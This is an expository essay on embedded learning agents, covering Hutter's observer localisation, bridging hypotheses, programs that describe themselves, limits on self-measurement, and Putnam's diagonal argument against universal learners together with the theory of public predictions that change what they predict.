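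A learner that compresses its data therefore has good reason to model whatever its commands control. Whether part of that model represents the learner itself depends on what else that part explains, such as why many links fail together. Sometimes the data are not enough to tell.

### Finding the observer in the world

A robot on the ceiling camera's picture can have a perfect model of the room and still not know which robot it is. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, counts this missing information as part of a theory's length. He uses two programs. The first, q, writes out the history of the whole world as a string of bits, much like the file of a very detailed film. The second, s, reads that string and extracts the data of one observer. To avoid arguments about human minds, Hutter takes a video camera as the observer, so s has to contain the camera's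 position, its orientation and what it can register. Among the pairs that reproduce all the data so far, he selects the one with the smallest

length of q + length of s,

and he predicts future data by running the same pair further. Finding the observer's data in the world is what he calls observer localisation, and the pair is a "complete" theory of everything.

Localising an observer normally takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so an index for the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking out one person among seven billion takes 33, for a total of 111. He guesses that a straightforward program for known physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might take a tenth of that. If a theory places us somewhere unremarkable in an enormous universe, specifying our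 location therefore adds very little to its length.

The same sum explains when it was right to replace an Earth-centred model of the solar system with a Sun-centred one. In the Sun-centred model, s must include an extra conversion from the planets' positions to what astronomers see from the Earth. If both models fit the data perfectly, the change is worthwhile when it shortens q by more than the conversion lengthens s.

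Localisation becomes expensive when the world contains too much. Consider a world that consists of every n-bit string, written one after another. For n = 3 it is

000 001 010 011 100 101 110 111.

The program for this world is tiny, since it contains little more than the number n. The world contains every n-bit string, so no observation can refute the theory. But s now has to specify which of the 2ⁿ strings belongs to the learner, which takes about n bits, as many as writing out the data. The theory also can't predict the next bit, because at any stage before the end, exactly half of the strings that fit the data so far continue with 0 and half with 1. For example, if n is 3 and the learner has seen 10, its string could be 100 or 101.

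Hutter's example of what he calls a theory of nothing is the string of all binary numbers in order (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on), which contains a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. A theory like this needs about a million bits to describe a million bits of data. If physics takes 160,000 bits, localisation takes 111, and the events that physics leaves to chance take another 300,000, the total is about 460,000 bits, so physics gives a much shorter description.

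A more interesting world contains the output of every program. To locate our universe in it, s has to specify the program that generates our universe, which takes the same information as an ordinary theory of physics. The total is therefore only a constant longer than for that theory alone. Hutter concludes that such a multiverse is nearly as good a theory as the one physicists find, if they find one.

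This example also shows that information can move freely between q and s. In the extreme case, q is empty and s contains the shortest program for the observer's data. No pair can be shorter than this by more than a constant, because q and s together are also a program for the data. Minimising the sum therefore does not guarantee that the learner will put a world in q and a viewpoint in s. Hutter suggests that if the best pair has a substantial q, one might try to treat that as evidence that an objective world exists.

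Hutter assumes that the observer is a computable process within the world, so q generates the learner along with everything else, and s only has to point to the learner. No real learner can run such a q, and whether a learner could even store a complete description of itself is a separate question.

Leuenberger objects to the choice of data. Damage to someone's visual cortex changes their experience even when the signals from their eyes stay the same, so a record of sensory signals leaves something out. He wants s to extract the activity of the whole brain. An artificial learner would then record its memory and internal computations along with its camera images. It could learn links between, for example, its computing load and its processor's temperature, which it could not express if the history contained only commands and images.

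### Bridging hypotheses

Even after s has found the camera, it has to convert physical states into data in the learner's format. A learner's data might include "pixel 7 reads 1", while its theory of the world is about voltages, atoms or coloured tiles. The bridging hypotheses that Demski and Garrabrant discuss connect the two. Learners need such hypotheses for naturalized induction, which Bensinger's *Naturalized Induction* defines as making accurate predictions with an algorithm that treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as reducible to the physical things it posits.

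Suppose a sensor points at a floor tile and reads 0, 1, 0, 1. On one hypothesis, the tile alternates between white and black, and a reading of 1 means black. On another, the tile is always black, and black produces a 0 on odd steps and a 1 on even steps. The second hypothesis has simpler physics but a more complicated bridge from physics to readings, so the two might have about the same total length. They will always make the same predictions for this sensor, but their predictions can differ for a second sensor pointed at the same tile. The first hypothesis already accounts for the alternation, while the second may have to add it to another bridge.

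Hutter's s covers both localisation and bridging, which are different kinds of information. Two identical robots in different rooms have the same bridge but different locations. If an engineer rewires one robot's camera so that every 0 becomes a 1, its bridge changes but not its location. Bensinger lists them as separate problems, one about sensible priors for bridging hypotheses and the other about reasoning when unsure which observer one is. A reader of *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?* (Bensinger, 2014) asked whether the agent's location belongs to the bridge, and Bensinger left this open.

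In the same discussion, Bensinger pointed out that a complete bridge has to specify when the learner has no data at all, for instance because it has been destroyed. The learner can't update on its own destruction, so it has to get this part right in advance. Hutter pads the record of a short-lived observer with zeros, which makes the end of the camera indistinguishable from an endless black picture.

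Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, looks for a version of Solomonoff's theory that would apply to such learners. He finds that we don't know which environments contain a given algorithm, how to score a learner that can change its own sensors, or what prior to use over possible realities. He also shows that limiting hypothesis size does not help. Suppose a learner considers every program shorter than 20 bits and runs each for at most 1,000 steps between observations. There are about a million such programs, so the learner needs far more than 1,000 steps. Any world that contains the learner has to carry out those steps too, so no such world is among its hypotheses. In Soares's terms, the learner assigns probability zero to its own existence. The argument applies to exact simulations of the world, so the same learner might still discover that a sensor follows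 its commands.

Another difficulty is that an outcome can depend on how an agent computes its action as well as on which action it takes. Solomonoff's and Hutter's models let the environment respond only to the agent's outputs. In Soares's "Heating Up" game, an agent can take one prize from a box, or it can crack the box open and take ten, which requires a lot of computation. A thermometer destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. A reader of So8res (2015), *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, the forum post about Soares's report, asked why the agent couldn't learn about this effect from sensors that measure its own heat. Such sensors would help, but the agent would also need a record of its computations to find out what the heat depends on.

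A commenter on another post, *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), doubted that the distinction between learners inside and outside the world is fundamental. The commenter argued that if a model of itself helps a learner explain its observations, a smart enough learner will acquire one, just as people start out thinking of mind and body as separate and later learn about the brain. This is close to Schmidhuber's argument and has the same limitation, which is that it works only for facts that leave traces in the learner's record, so the commenter assumed that the learner could learn without destroying itself first.

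Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have since proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a formal theory of such learners. The theory uses hypotheses that can leave some probabilities unspecified. Kosoy explains it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

One might also object that bridging hypotheses are a leftover of dualism. If the learner is a physical system and understands itself completely, its description of its own data should turn into a description of its hardware, leaving nothing to connect. Bensinger accepts that the learner could stop believing in a fundamental divide between its data and the world. But he argues that it would still need two kinds of representation, because data cause updates and hypotheses undergo them. Without a connection between the two, the learner would collect data and never learn from them. This reply seems right about why there has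 to be some bridge, but Bensinger admits that it doesn't tell us how to weigh a complicated bridge against complicated physics.

### The choice of language

These comparisons all use code lengths, which, like K, depend on the choice of universal machine (the reference machine). Stating the link between command and sensor might take 18 bits on one machine and 800 on another. A learner using the first machine would adopt the link after about 25 steps, and one using the second would adopt it after about 1,120. If a regularity keeps recurring, the choice of machine only delays its adoption. Hutter similarly says that his conclusions typically don't depend on such details.

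This answer fails when the hypotheses fit the data equally well, as they do for the two synchronised robots. Their relative weights then depend entirely on the lengths of their descriptions. If the description of the robot on the left happens to be 5 bits shorter on one machine, a learner using that machine will favour the hypothesis that it is that robot by 32 to 1 until the robots diverge. The two hypotheses about the floor tile have the same problem as long as the learner has only one sensor.

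Bennett thinks this is a good reason to give up priors based on code length, including the one in Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence. In his Stack Theory, a learner chooses the weakest rule that fits, meaning the one that the most statements in the learner's language extend. He compared this with choosing the shortest rule in small, randomly generated worlds, and the choices differed on about 31% of the tasks. When all unseen constraints were equally likely, the weakest rule was always the best choice, while the shortest was worse by 13 bits on average, or a factor of about 8,000 in the odds of generalising correctly. When the constraints had different probabilities, the weakest rule fell short of the best choice by 0.2 bits on average, and the shortest by 7.3 bits.

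The perfect score in the first case follows from the set-up, because weakness is provably optimal when all extensions are equally likely. Bennett also measured a rule's length by counting its terms in a vocabulary of 9 to 13 items, which is only a proxy for program length on a universal machine.

Weakness depends on which statements the language contains, though not on how one abbreviates them. Suppose a language has only two basic statements, a and b, which contradict each other. Each has one completion, itself, so they are equally weak. If we add a statement c that is compatible with a but not with b, a has two completions and b still has one. The learner now prefers a, although the data have not changed.

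## Whether a learner can hold a complete description of itself

Hutter's theory of everything needs a program that generates the whole world, including the observer in it. Someone outside the world could write this program down and keep it anywhere. For a learner inside the world, the program would also have to cover the memory that holds the program, and a common argument concludes that this is impossible:

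1. A complete model of the world includes a complete model of everything in the world.
2. The learner is in the world, and the model is part of the learner.
3. The model therefore includes a complete model of itself.
4. A complete model of a thing has a separate part for every part of that thing.
5. The model therefore contains a copy of itself, which contains another copy, and so on without end. A finite learner has no room for them all.

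*Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) applies the argument to civilisations. An accurate simulation of our universe would include a species that simulates the universe on its own computer, that simulation would include another such species, and so on. The paper concludes that nobody can simulate the universe from within, however powerful computers become. *Modeling observers as physical systems representing the world from within* (Realpe-Gómez, 2018) describes the same regress for a brain that represents itself, and gives the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's account of how it stops. In that account, the brain treats its model of the world as the world itself and cannot discover that the model is a model. The regress stops because the model is incomplete, since it leaves out this fact about itself.

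If premise 4 is false, there is less reason to give up completeness. A description doesn't need a separate piece of text for each part of a thing, because one piece can account for several parts. The premise is true of scale models, though. A model village that shows every building in the village, including the model village itself, needs a smaller model inside it, and a smaller one inside that.

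### A program that prints itself

This program in the language Python prints its own text:

```
t = 'print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)'
print("t =", repr(t)); print(t)
```

The first line stores the 31 characters of the second line under the name t. The second line has two commands. One reproduces the first line by printing "t =" followed by the stored text in quotation marks, which `repr` adds. The other reproduces the second line by printing the stored text without the marks. The program is 68 characters long, not counting the line break, and it can print all of them while storing only 31 because it prints the stored text twice.

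*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) uses a similar program to illustrate the difference between an active program and its code, which is a passive string of characters. John von Neumann made the same distinction in the 1940s, when he asked how a machine could build a copy of itself. He concluded that it needs working machinery and a tape describing that machinery, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang explain in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (2026). The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine can simply copy it.

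Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem extends this from printing to any computation. Suppose f is a computable function of a program's text p and some other input x. Then there is a program e such that, for every x,

the result of running e on x = f(e, x).

Whatever a program can do with the text of another program, some program can do with its own. If f returns p unchanged, e prints itself. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) derives this case from the theorem. If f counts the characters of p, e prints its own length. If f runs p for a thousand steps on a simulated computer, e simulates the first thousand steps of its own run. Kleene's proof amounts to building a self-reproducing program, and *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) notes that he did this before anyone had built a computer.

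The theorem lets us give a learner its own code with a modest increase in length. If the code is ten million bits long, adding a stored copy and a short routine that rebuilds the full text from it brings the total to a little over twenty million bits. Compressing the copy would make the total smaller.

A longer version of the Python program could include descriptions of the software and hardware that run it, because the software and the hardware design are both finite. This addresses a possible objection, that the program doesn't really describe itself because it relies on them. Zhang and colleagues make a similar point about copying a file, which depends on an operating system that isn't in the file.

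Nesting can also continue forever when there is enough room. *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018) uses Kleene's technique to design a finite set of coloured tiles that fit together into large blocks, each of which behaves like a single tile from the same set. The blocks form still larger blocks, and on an infinite floor this never stops. A finite learner could easily store the list of tiles, though not all the levels they form.

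In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) constructs an idealised machine that knows facts of arithmetic and facts about its own knowledge. It knows exactly which program it is, but it doesn't know that everything it knows is true, although it is. An earlier result by Timothy Carlson gives the opposite combination, a machine that knows its knowledge is true and knows that it has some code, but not which code. Earlier proofs had shown that such a machine cannot know both its own code and that its knowledge is true.

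### The state of the moment

A program's text stays the same while it runs, but its working memory keeps changing. A complete description of the learner as a physical system would have to include that memory's current contents, and a version of the containment argument does apply to such a description.

Suppose the learner has N bits of memory. A record of n bits is supposed to describe all N, and the other N − n bits are working memory. Each value of the record describes only one complete state. As the record has 2ⁿ possible values, it can be correct in at most 2ⁿ of the learner's 2ᴺ possible states, which is a fraction of

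2ⁿ/2ᴺ = 1/2ᴺ⁻ⁿ.

If a learner has five bits of record and three of working memory, the record can be correct in at most 32 of the learner's 256 states. With ten bits of working memory, the record can be correct in at most one state in 1,024, however long the record is. Compression doesn't help, because the limit holds for any code.

In the remaining states, the working memory happens to hold what the record implies, for example all zeros. A hibernating laptop avoids this problem by stopping its work and writing the contents of its working memory to disk. But the file doesn't describe the rest of the disk, and it is out of date soon after the laptop wakes up.

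The learner might instead store its code and an early state, and calculate the present state from them. Suppose it needs ten steps to simulate one step of its own run. At step 1,000, its simulation has reached step 100. The simulated learner is also running a simulation, which has reached step 10, and the simulation inside that one has reached step 1. The nesting stops there, so self-simulation isn't contradictory, but the simulation falls further behind the longer the learner runs.

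A learner could do better if it found shortcuts, which produce a computation's output in fewer steps. Calude, Campbell and colleagues (2008), in *Strong Determinism vs. Computability*, prove that a universal computer cannot have a shortcut for every computation. For any given output, some program produces it in the fewest steps, so that program has no shortcut.

The proof leaves plenty of room for predicting slow programs. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to a million one at a time needs about a million additions, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the result in three operations. A learner that works things out the long way can therefore sometimes know its result early. If it already uses the fastest method, it can't. (Whether it can still be right about itself once it reacts to the prediction is a different problem.)

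### Given and inspected descriptions

Nothing so far explains how the learner would get its description. According to Calude and colleagues, von Neumann distinguished between a "passive" description, which an outside agent supplies, and an "active" one, which the system obtains by inspecting itself. They agree that a finite system can contain a passive description and use it to simulate itself, but deny that it can generally obtain such a description by inspecting itself. Svozil similarly calls obtaining a complete theory of oneself "an altogether different issue" from having one.

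One reason a learner may be unable to hold a complete description of itself is that inspecting its state can destroy the information it is looking for. Edward Moore studied this problem in the 1950s using automata, machines that have a finite number of states and respond to each input with an output and a change of state. *Finite automata models of quantized systems* (Svozil, 2018) summarises Moore's problem as finding the unknown initial state of a known automaton by experimenting on a single copy.

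*Computational universes* and *Undecidability everywhere?* both use the example of an automaton with three states and three inputs, each numbered 1 to 3. The automaton outputs 1 if the input matches its state and 0 if it doesn't, then moves to the state with the same number as the input. Suppose it starts in state 2 and we try input 1. The output is 0, so we know that it started in state 2 or state 3. But it would now be in state 1 in either case, so no later experiment can tell us which it was, even though we know the rule and the present state.

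With two copies in the same initial state, we could give input 1 to one and input 2 to the other, and the two outputs would always identify that state. A learner normally has only one copy of itself, but if it can save and restore its state, it can run any number of experiments from the same starting point.

In a 2016 paper, Svozil gives a more general argument, assuming that a measurement always changes the property it measures. He concedes that in classical physics the disturbance could in principle be arbitrarily small, for instance when a very light pendulum measures a very heavy one, and he relies on quantum mechanics to rule this out. A computer can also read a bit of its memory without flipping it. These arguments are therefore weak evidence against complete self-description in a program that reads its own source file, but much better evidence against it in a system that has to disturb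 its parts to measure them.

The other difficulty is working out a rule from behaviour. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012) discusses Moore's result that, for any machine and any finite set of experiments on it, some different machine would have given the same results. Suppose a lamp has lit up at each of the first 1,000 presses of a button. A machine that lights the lamp at every press would produce this result, but so would one that counts presses and stops lighting the lamp after the thousandth. The same is true when a learner experiments on itself.

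Moore's theorem rules out certainty but allows good guesses. The counting machine needs about a thousand states, so a learner that knew its own machinery had fewer than a hundred could dismiss it. A learner using MDL would also prefer the plain lamp, because the counting machine takes extra bits to describe and fits the data no better. Since the theorem applies to every machine, it gives the learner no more reason to doubt its model of itself than its model of the lamp.

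### Observers inside what they measure

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proves that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result covers classical and quantum systems, whether deterministic or not.

*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains why the classical case is almost obvious. The observer's conclusions depend only on its own state, so it draws the same conclusions in any two states of the whole system that differ only outside the observer. Such pairs exist because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. For example, if three bits of a five-bit world make up the observer, the world has 32 possible states but the observer has only eight, so each observer state is compatible with four world states.

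This assumes that the two outside bits can vary while the observer stays the same. If a law always made them equal to two of the observer's own bits, the world would have only eight possible states and the observer could tell them all apart. Breuer's theorem concerns only the present state, so it doesn't prevent an observer from having a correct record of an earlier state or a correct statement of the laws. A second observer could check the first from outside, but, as *Undecidable classical properties of observers* points out, the second has the same limitation when describing itself.

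In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) tested whether these limits would disappear if an observer had full access to its own state. They used a simplified classical physics of particles with positions and momenta. Their observers learn about an object by physically interacting with it, which leaves a record in the observer. In one version the record is half of the observer's variables, such as its positions, and in another it is the observer's complete state.

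If the observer had only partial information about the initial state of its measuring equipment, it could learn at most half of the object's variables. For example, if it learned a single particle's position, it could not also learn the momentum. When Gonda and colleagues required that repeating a measurement give the same result, some limit remained even for observers with complete access to themselves. These results depend on the linear interactions that the model allows, and the model assumes that the observer already knows how the interaction works. They suggest that an observer may know its own state perfectly without knowing what that state is evidence of.

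### Whether self-models can only be heuristic

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, draw a stronger conclusion, that "self-representation can at best be heuristic". They assume that a finite system and its finite environment interact weakly enough that they are not entangled, so each has a state of its own. Information passes between them only through a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. To interpret those bits, the system needs a quantum reference frame, which is a physical standard of comparison such as a metre stick.

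Their theorem is that a system cannot use such a standard to determine how many degrees of freedom the standard has, how many bits it reads, or its complete input–output behaviour. The same applies to the system's other standards and to those of other systems. If we divide a system into two components, neither can determine these facts about the other. It follows that any such system can receive inputs it cannot predict, and that adding higher levels to its model never makes the model complete. Perfect prediction would require the system and its environment to become entangled, so they would no longer be separate systems.

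The main step in the proof is that a standard always has more parts than the number of bits it reads, so it cannot count its own parts. This seems right if it has to observe them all at once. But a device that reads ten bits can read the number 1,000, even though it couldn't observe 1,000 parts at once, and it could read a much longer description a piece at a time. The step therefore covers only what the system can find out by direct observation, not what somebody might tell it.

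Fields and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that their results allow systems to have models of themselves, and rule out only constructing these models from observations and testing them against observations. They note that for classical systems, the theorem also follows from Moore's. They add that even if a system had the program for one of its standards, it could not in general determine how the standard behaves, because no procedure can do this for every program. A system could still determine how a particular program behaves, such as the one that prints itself.

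Self-models can only be heuristic if "heuristic" means that the learner's own observations can never prove its self-model complete. By Moore's theorem, the same is true of the learner's model of a lamp. But a self-model doesn't have to be inaccurate or leave anything out, since an engineer can give a program its exact source code.

A system can test a single prediction of its self-model, so the claim that it cannot test the model is also too strong. If a chess program's self-model predicts that it will open with the king's pawn and it opens with the queen's, the model was wrong. Successful predictions would never prove the model right, and the program has to rely on its own record of the move, but we accept both limitations when we test anything else.

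Fields and colleagues give a neural network in training as one example. Each connection has only its own weight, and no component has access to the whole architecture or to the function the network computes. This is a fair description of a standard design, but an engineer could save the weights to a file and let the network read it. Zhang and colleagues discuss this kind of access because they think a system needs an adequate description of itself to keep improving itself without help. They find no evidence that current language models have complete access to themselves, and they treat this as a judgement about how the models are built rather than a consequence of Kleene's theorem.

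### Capacity in a big world

A learner that has its own code still has to use it with limited memory. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes this limit for agents inside a computation such as the Game of Life. The agent is an automaton with inputs, outputs and an internal state, and its capacity is at most the size of its internal state space, which is finite. An automaton whose internal state is ten on-off cells has 1,024 possible configurations. Without input, it must return to an earlier configuration within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself, so it can't produce a sequence with a longer period. One step of the agent may also take several steps of the environment, so the agent generally can't observe the world as finely or as quickly as the world changes.

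The paper then measures how well an agent's past predicts its future behaviour. It calls this quantity interactivity:

K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour).

An agent's interactivity is close to zero if it always outputs 0, because its future is simple even without its past, or if it outputs fresh coin tosses, because its past doesn't help predict them. An agent that keeps repeating the same 1,000 random bits scores about 1,000 over the next 1,000 steps, but it needs enough memory to hold those bits. The paper's first theorem is that the highest possible interactivity lies between a fixed fraction of the agent's capacity and its full capacity, up to a constant. The paper proves the lower bound by constructing an agent that simulates a much smaller automaton and uses the rest of its memory to store its history.

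The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates its behaviour, so the behaviour can't be more complex than the agent. But the paper counts inputs as part of behaviour, and inputs from a large environment can be more complex than the agent. The argument is more convincing for an agent that observes only its own outputs.

In the experiments, an agent of this kind produced a list of 1,000 numbers at each step, and a linear predictor tried to forecast the agent's later outputs. The agent was rewarded for outputs that the predictor could forecast if it kept learning but not if it stopped. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear activation soon failed to produce anything predictable. Deep linear networks settled into slowly changing waves and kept up their interactivity. Making them wider helped a little, and adding layers helped much more.

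A second theorem states that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. The reward is zero by definition once the predictor stops changing, so the theorem doesn't show that every embedded learner has to keep revising its self-model. For example, a thermostat with a correct description of its own switching rule would work no worse if that description never changed.

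## Predictions that change what they predict

A learner with a perfect copy of its own code can still be unable to predict an event that depends on its prediction. For example, a device could read the learner's forecast p, the probability that the next bit is 1, and emit 1 if p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The learner always assigns the emitted bit a probability of at most 0.5, so encoding it with this forecast takes at least one bit. If p is 0.3, the device emits 1, which takes 1.74 bits. If p is 0.8, it emits 0, which takes 2.32 bits.

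The learner does best by forecasting a 0.5 probability of a 1 every time, for a loss of exactly one bit per symbol. The device then emits only zeros, but the learner can't use this pattern because the device emits a 1 as soon as the forecast drops below 0.5.

Suppose the learner uses Laplace's rule instead. Its first forecast is 1/2, so the device emits 0. The next forecast is 1/3, so the device emits 1, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. The output alternates between 0 and 1 forever. This learner needs about 1,005 bits to record the first 1,000 symbols, although a one-line program can print the whole sequence.

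The same trick works against any learner whose forecasts a program can calculate. Another program can run the learner's code on the symbols so far, apply the device's rule to the forecast and print the next symbol. If the learner's code is 10,000 bits long and the rest takes 100 bits, this program can print the sequence forever with only 10,100 bits of code, while the learner needs at least a million bits to record the first million symbols.

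### Putnam's argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which aimed to define how strongly any evidence supports any hypothesis. Putnam thought of such a logic as the design for a learning machine. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out a simplified version, which has two premises:

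1. A program can calculate the learner's forecast after any string of observations.
2. If the data follow a computable pattern, the learner eventually gives every next bit a probability above ½.

By premise 1, a program can generate the device's output, so the output is a computable pattern. By premise 2, the learner must eventually give each bit of that output a probability above ½. But the device emits only bits that the learner has given a probability of ½ or less, so no learner satisfies both premises. This is a diagonal argument, since it builds a case that runs a procedure and then does the opposite of the procedure's result.

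A program that can calculate p only to some requested accuracy may be unable to tell whether p is exactly 0.5. It can instead calculate p to within 0.01 and emit a bit whose probability is at most 0.51. Each symbol then takes at least 0.97 bits, and the argument still works if premise 2 requires a probability above 0.6.

Carnap rejected premise 2. He wanted to consider only laws of finite span, in which the probability of a symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols just before it. This rules out Putnam's example, the law that all prime-numbered positions are red. If we accept the restriction, the argument fails, because a computable learner can learn every deterministic law of finite span, and the device's response to that learner is not such a law. Putnam replied that existing scientific methods could discover the law about primes, and that an adequate theory of induction therefore has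 to allow for it.

Putnam also thought scientists had a method that escaped his argument. They keep a list of the hypotheses people have proposed and use the first one that the data haven't refuted. If anyone proposes the true pattern, the scientists will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg answers that this method and Bayesian learning are in the same position. If a program supplies the list, the device can run that program too and produce an output that isn't on the list. If people supply the list from outside, they could also supply new hypotheses to a Bayesian learner.

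The universal mixture satisfies premise 2 but not premise 1. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that approximating the mixture's forecasts requires a decision about when to stop and announce a number. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and the argument applies to it again.

### How complicated the device has to be

The device's sequence is never much more complicated than the learner it defeats. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proves that

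K(sequence) ≤ K(learner) + a constant,

where the constant covers the instruction to do the opposite. Legg's learners name the next bit outright instead of giving it a probability, and they have learned a sequence once they stop making mistakes. He notes that letting the learner randomise its answers would not help, because a program could estimate its probabilities and choose the less likely bit.

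So a learner needs a program of at least about n bits to learn every sequence that has a program of up to n bits, because otherwise its own opposing sequence would be among them. Legg also shows that slightly more than n bits are enough. The learner stores one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have printed enough symbols, then predicts with one that matches the data. For n = 1,000, the learner needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

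No such limit applies to individual sequences. A learner that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all zeros from some point on, even if the beginning takes a billion bits to describe.

Legg's result gives a complicated learner some protection, because a program much shorter than the learner can't work out all the learner's forecasts and so can't oppose them all. But an embedded learner may display its forecasts where other systems can read them. A device that reads the display can defeat the learner while being far simpler, because it only has to compare the displayed number with 0.5.

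Such a device would defeat even the universal mixture if something could calculate and display the mixture's forecasts. The mixture would need at least one bit to encode each symbol. By dominance, however, no computable hypothesis could do much better on the same string, which would depend on forecasts that no program can calculate.

### Adding a level

A hierarchical learner might detect the device if it has a second level that monitors the first and includes a latent variable for whether something is opposing the forecasts. If the device reads only the first level's forecast, then after a few dozen symbols the second level puts almost all its probability on the device being present. When the first level forecasts 0.3, the second predicts a 1 with near certainty, and recording it takes almost no bits.

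If the learner announces the second level's forecast instead, the device reads that forecast and emits 0. A third level could correct the second, but the device would then read the third. However many levels there are, the learner has to announce some number, and all its levels together form a single program, so Putnam's argument applies to the whole hierarchy.

More powerful computation doesn't help either. If the learner can consult an oracle that reports which programs halt, a device with the same oracle can calculate the learner's forecasts and produce outcomes that contradict them. Sterkenburg explains that this is true at every level of a standard hierarchy of oracles, where each oracle can answer questions the previous one can't.

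The learner's model of the device can still be entirely correct, including the rule that a forecast below 0.5 produces a 1 and any other forecast produces a 0. If the learner privately recorded "the next bit will be 1" and then announced a forecast of 0.3, the private prediction would be right every time. The learner fails only at announcing a forecast that is still accurate after the device has read it.

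### When the response is gradual

Social scientists had studied this problem before Putnam. A forecast of a price or an election can affect the result, so they distinguished private predictions, like the note in the envelope, from public ones. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, asked whether a public prediction can be correct when people respond to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election polls that year.

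Suppose that a forecast of a traffic jam persuades some drivers to stay at home, so that the chance of a jam is

R(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p.

Suppose an event has a 0.9 chance of happening if nobody hears a forecast, and announcing a forecast of p changes that chance to R(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p. Announcing 0.9 lowers the chance to 0.36, so that forecast would be badly wrong. A correct forecast has to satisfy p = R(p), which makes it a fixed point of R. Solving p = 0.9 − 0.6p gives p = 0.5625.

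*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) gives the general 1954 result that a correct public prediction exists if the response is continuous and bounded. The proof is short for a single probability. Both p and R(p) lie between 0 and 1, so R(p) − p is zero or more when p = 0 and zero or less when p = 1. If R is continuous, then R(p) = p for some p between 0 and 1, inclusive. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used, extends this to forecasts of several quantities at once.

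For the threshold device, R(p) is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The difference R(p) − p is therefore above 0.5 for every forecast below 0.5, and −0.5 or lower for every other forecast. It jumps from positive to negative without ever equalling zero, so no forecast is correct.

People come in whole numbers, but a crowd's response to a forecast can be nearly continuous if its members differ. Suppose each of 1,000 drivers stays at home once the forecast share of drivers on the road reaches a personal limit, and the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The actual share falls in steps of 0.001 as the forecast rises, and a forecast of one half is correct to within about 0.001. But if all the drivers have the same limit of one half, the crowd is a threshold device, and everyone goes out when the forecast is below one half and stays at home otherwise.

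A correct forecast may still be uninformative. Suppose the response is continuous but steep, falling linearly from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51. A forecast of 0.5 is now correct, but the learner still needs one bit per symbol, as it did with the threshold device.

There can also be several correct forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, while depositors in a bank run are trackers. If announcing a probability p of a bank run makes the actual probability 3p² − 2p³, the forecasts 0, ½ and 1 are all correct. The forecaster can't choose between them using the fixed-point condition alone, even though a forecast of 1 would ruin the bank.

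### Finding the fixed point

To calculate a correct forecast in advance, the forecaster has to know how people will respond to it, including how many will believe it. If only half of the drivers in the traffic example pay attention, the chance of a jam might be 0.9 − 0.3p. The correct forecast would then be 0.692, and announcing 0.5625 would produce a chance of 0.731. Palacio-Vera calls these requirements stringent and warns that forecasters may never discover the correct prediction even when one exists.

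Sometimes they can find it by trial and error. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.9 on the first day and, on each later day, announces the previous day's actual chance. The forecasts are 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.490, 0.606 and so on. Each is only 60% as far from 0.5625 as the one before, so after ten days the error is about 0.002. This works because the response changes by less than the forecast does. With the threshold device, the forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

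*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) studies forecasters who want to minimise their squared error when a decision maker responds to their forecasts. Their best forecasts are generally biased unless they know exactly how the decision maker will respond, in which case they can correct for the response in full and be right on average.

For example, suppose that announcing a price p leads to an actual price of 90 − b·p, where b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. A forecast of 56.25 is right on average but always off by 22.5. A forecast of 52.9 is biased, since it leads to an average price of 58.2, but its expected squared error is about 6% smaller. The actual price varies less under the lower forecast because b multiplies a smaller number.

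For yes-or-no events, even a forecaster who knows exactly how the event's probability responds to the forecast has a reason to move away from the fixed point. In the original traffic example, announcing 0.5625 gives an expected squared error of 0.2461, while announcing 0.545 gives 0.2455. The lower forecast raises the chance of a jam to 0.573, which makes the outcome slightly easier to predict. The difference is tiny here, but it shows that a learner can reduce its error by influencing the event as well as by predicting it accurately.

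Even a well-behaved system may not respond smoothly to predictions about it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even for otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

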